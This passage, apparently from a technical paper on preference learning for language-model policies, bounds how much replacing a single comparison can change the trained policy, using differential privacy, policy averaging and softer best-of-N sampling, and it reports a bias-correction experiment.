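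Policy optimisation does not use the comparisons again, so the same limit applies to any policy it produces. For a loss between 0 and 1, γₙ is at most tanh(ε/2) on average over the randomness, at any β. The bound holds even for best-of-N sampling, which has no finite K, because the noise in the fit spreads out the points at which the policy would otherwise jump.

| Privacy parameter ε | γₙ, at most |
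|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.999 |

Only small values of ε give a useful bound, and these require a lot of noise. One standard method adds random noise to the fitted weights. For the penalised linear model with λ = 0.1, 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, setting ε = 1 can add noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 to a score difference. A shift of 0.5 is enough to move a prediction from 0.5 to about 0.62. At ε = 0.1, the maximum standard deviation rises to 5, which would be larger than most real score differences. With a million comparisons at the same ε, it falls to 0.05.

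The noise isn't worth adding to this linear model, since the ordinary fit already has a proven ζ of at most 0.002. Differential privacy is more useful for deep networks, which have no comparable proof. Capping each comparison's gradient and adding noise at every training step gives them a guarantee of nearly the same form without requiring a convex loss.

Averaging policies also avoids K. A developer could split the data into M parts, train a separate preference model and policy on each, and choose one of the M policies at random for every request. Replacing one comparison then changes the overall distribution of responses by at most 1/M in total variation, however unstable each pipeline is. With 100 pipelines, this bound would be 0.01, but each pipeline would learn from only a hundredth of the comparisons, and the developer would have to run all of them.

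### Making the policy step less sensitive

Raising β lowers K in proportion and keeps the policy closer to the reference, but it doesn't change ζ. A developer who samples at a temperature of 1 keeps the full benefit. One who uses best-of-N can sample from the N responses with weights exp(r/β) instead of always picking the top-scoring one, so that small differences between nearly tied scores no longer decide the outcome.

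Better estimates during optimisation reduce the error left over when training stops short of the exact solution, though they lower neither ζ nor K. Horwitz and colleagues address one source of that error, the bias that comes from estimating a risk-adjusted win probability from a few sampled opponents. Longer training does not remove this bias, so they use the samples already drawn to keep a running estimate of it, which they subtract at each step.

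In a small simulated Bradley-Terry game with 15 sampled opponents per step, the correction reduced the final squared error in the logits from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the distance from the exact equilibrium fell about sevenfold. With several hundred opponents per step, the bias was already negligible, and the correction made the result slightly worse. The experiment did not test whether the correction brings policies trained on neighbouring datasets closer together.
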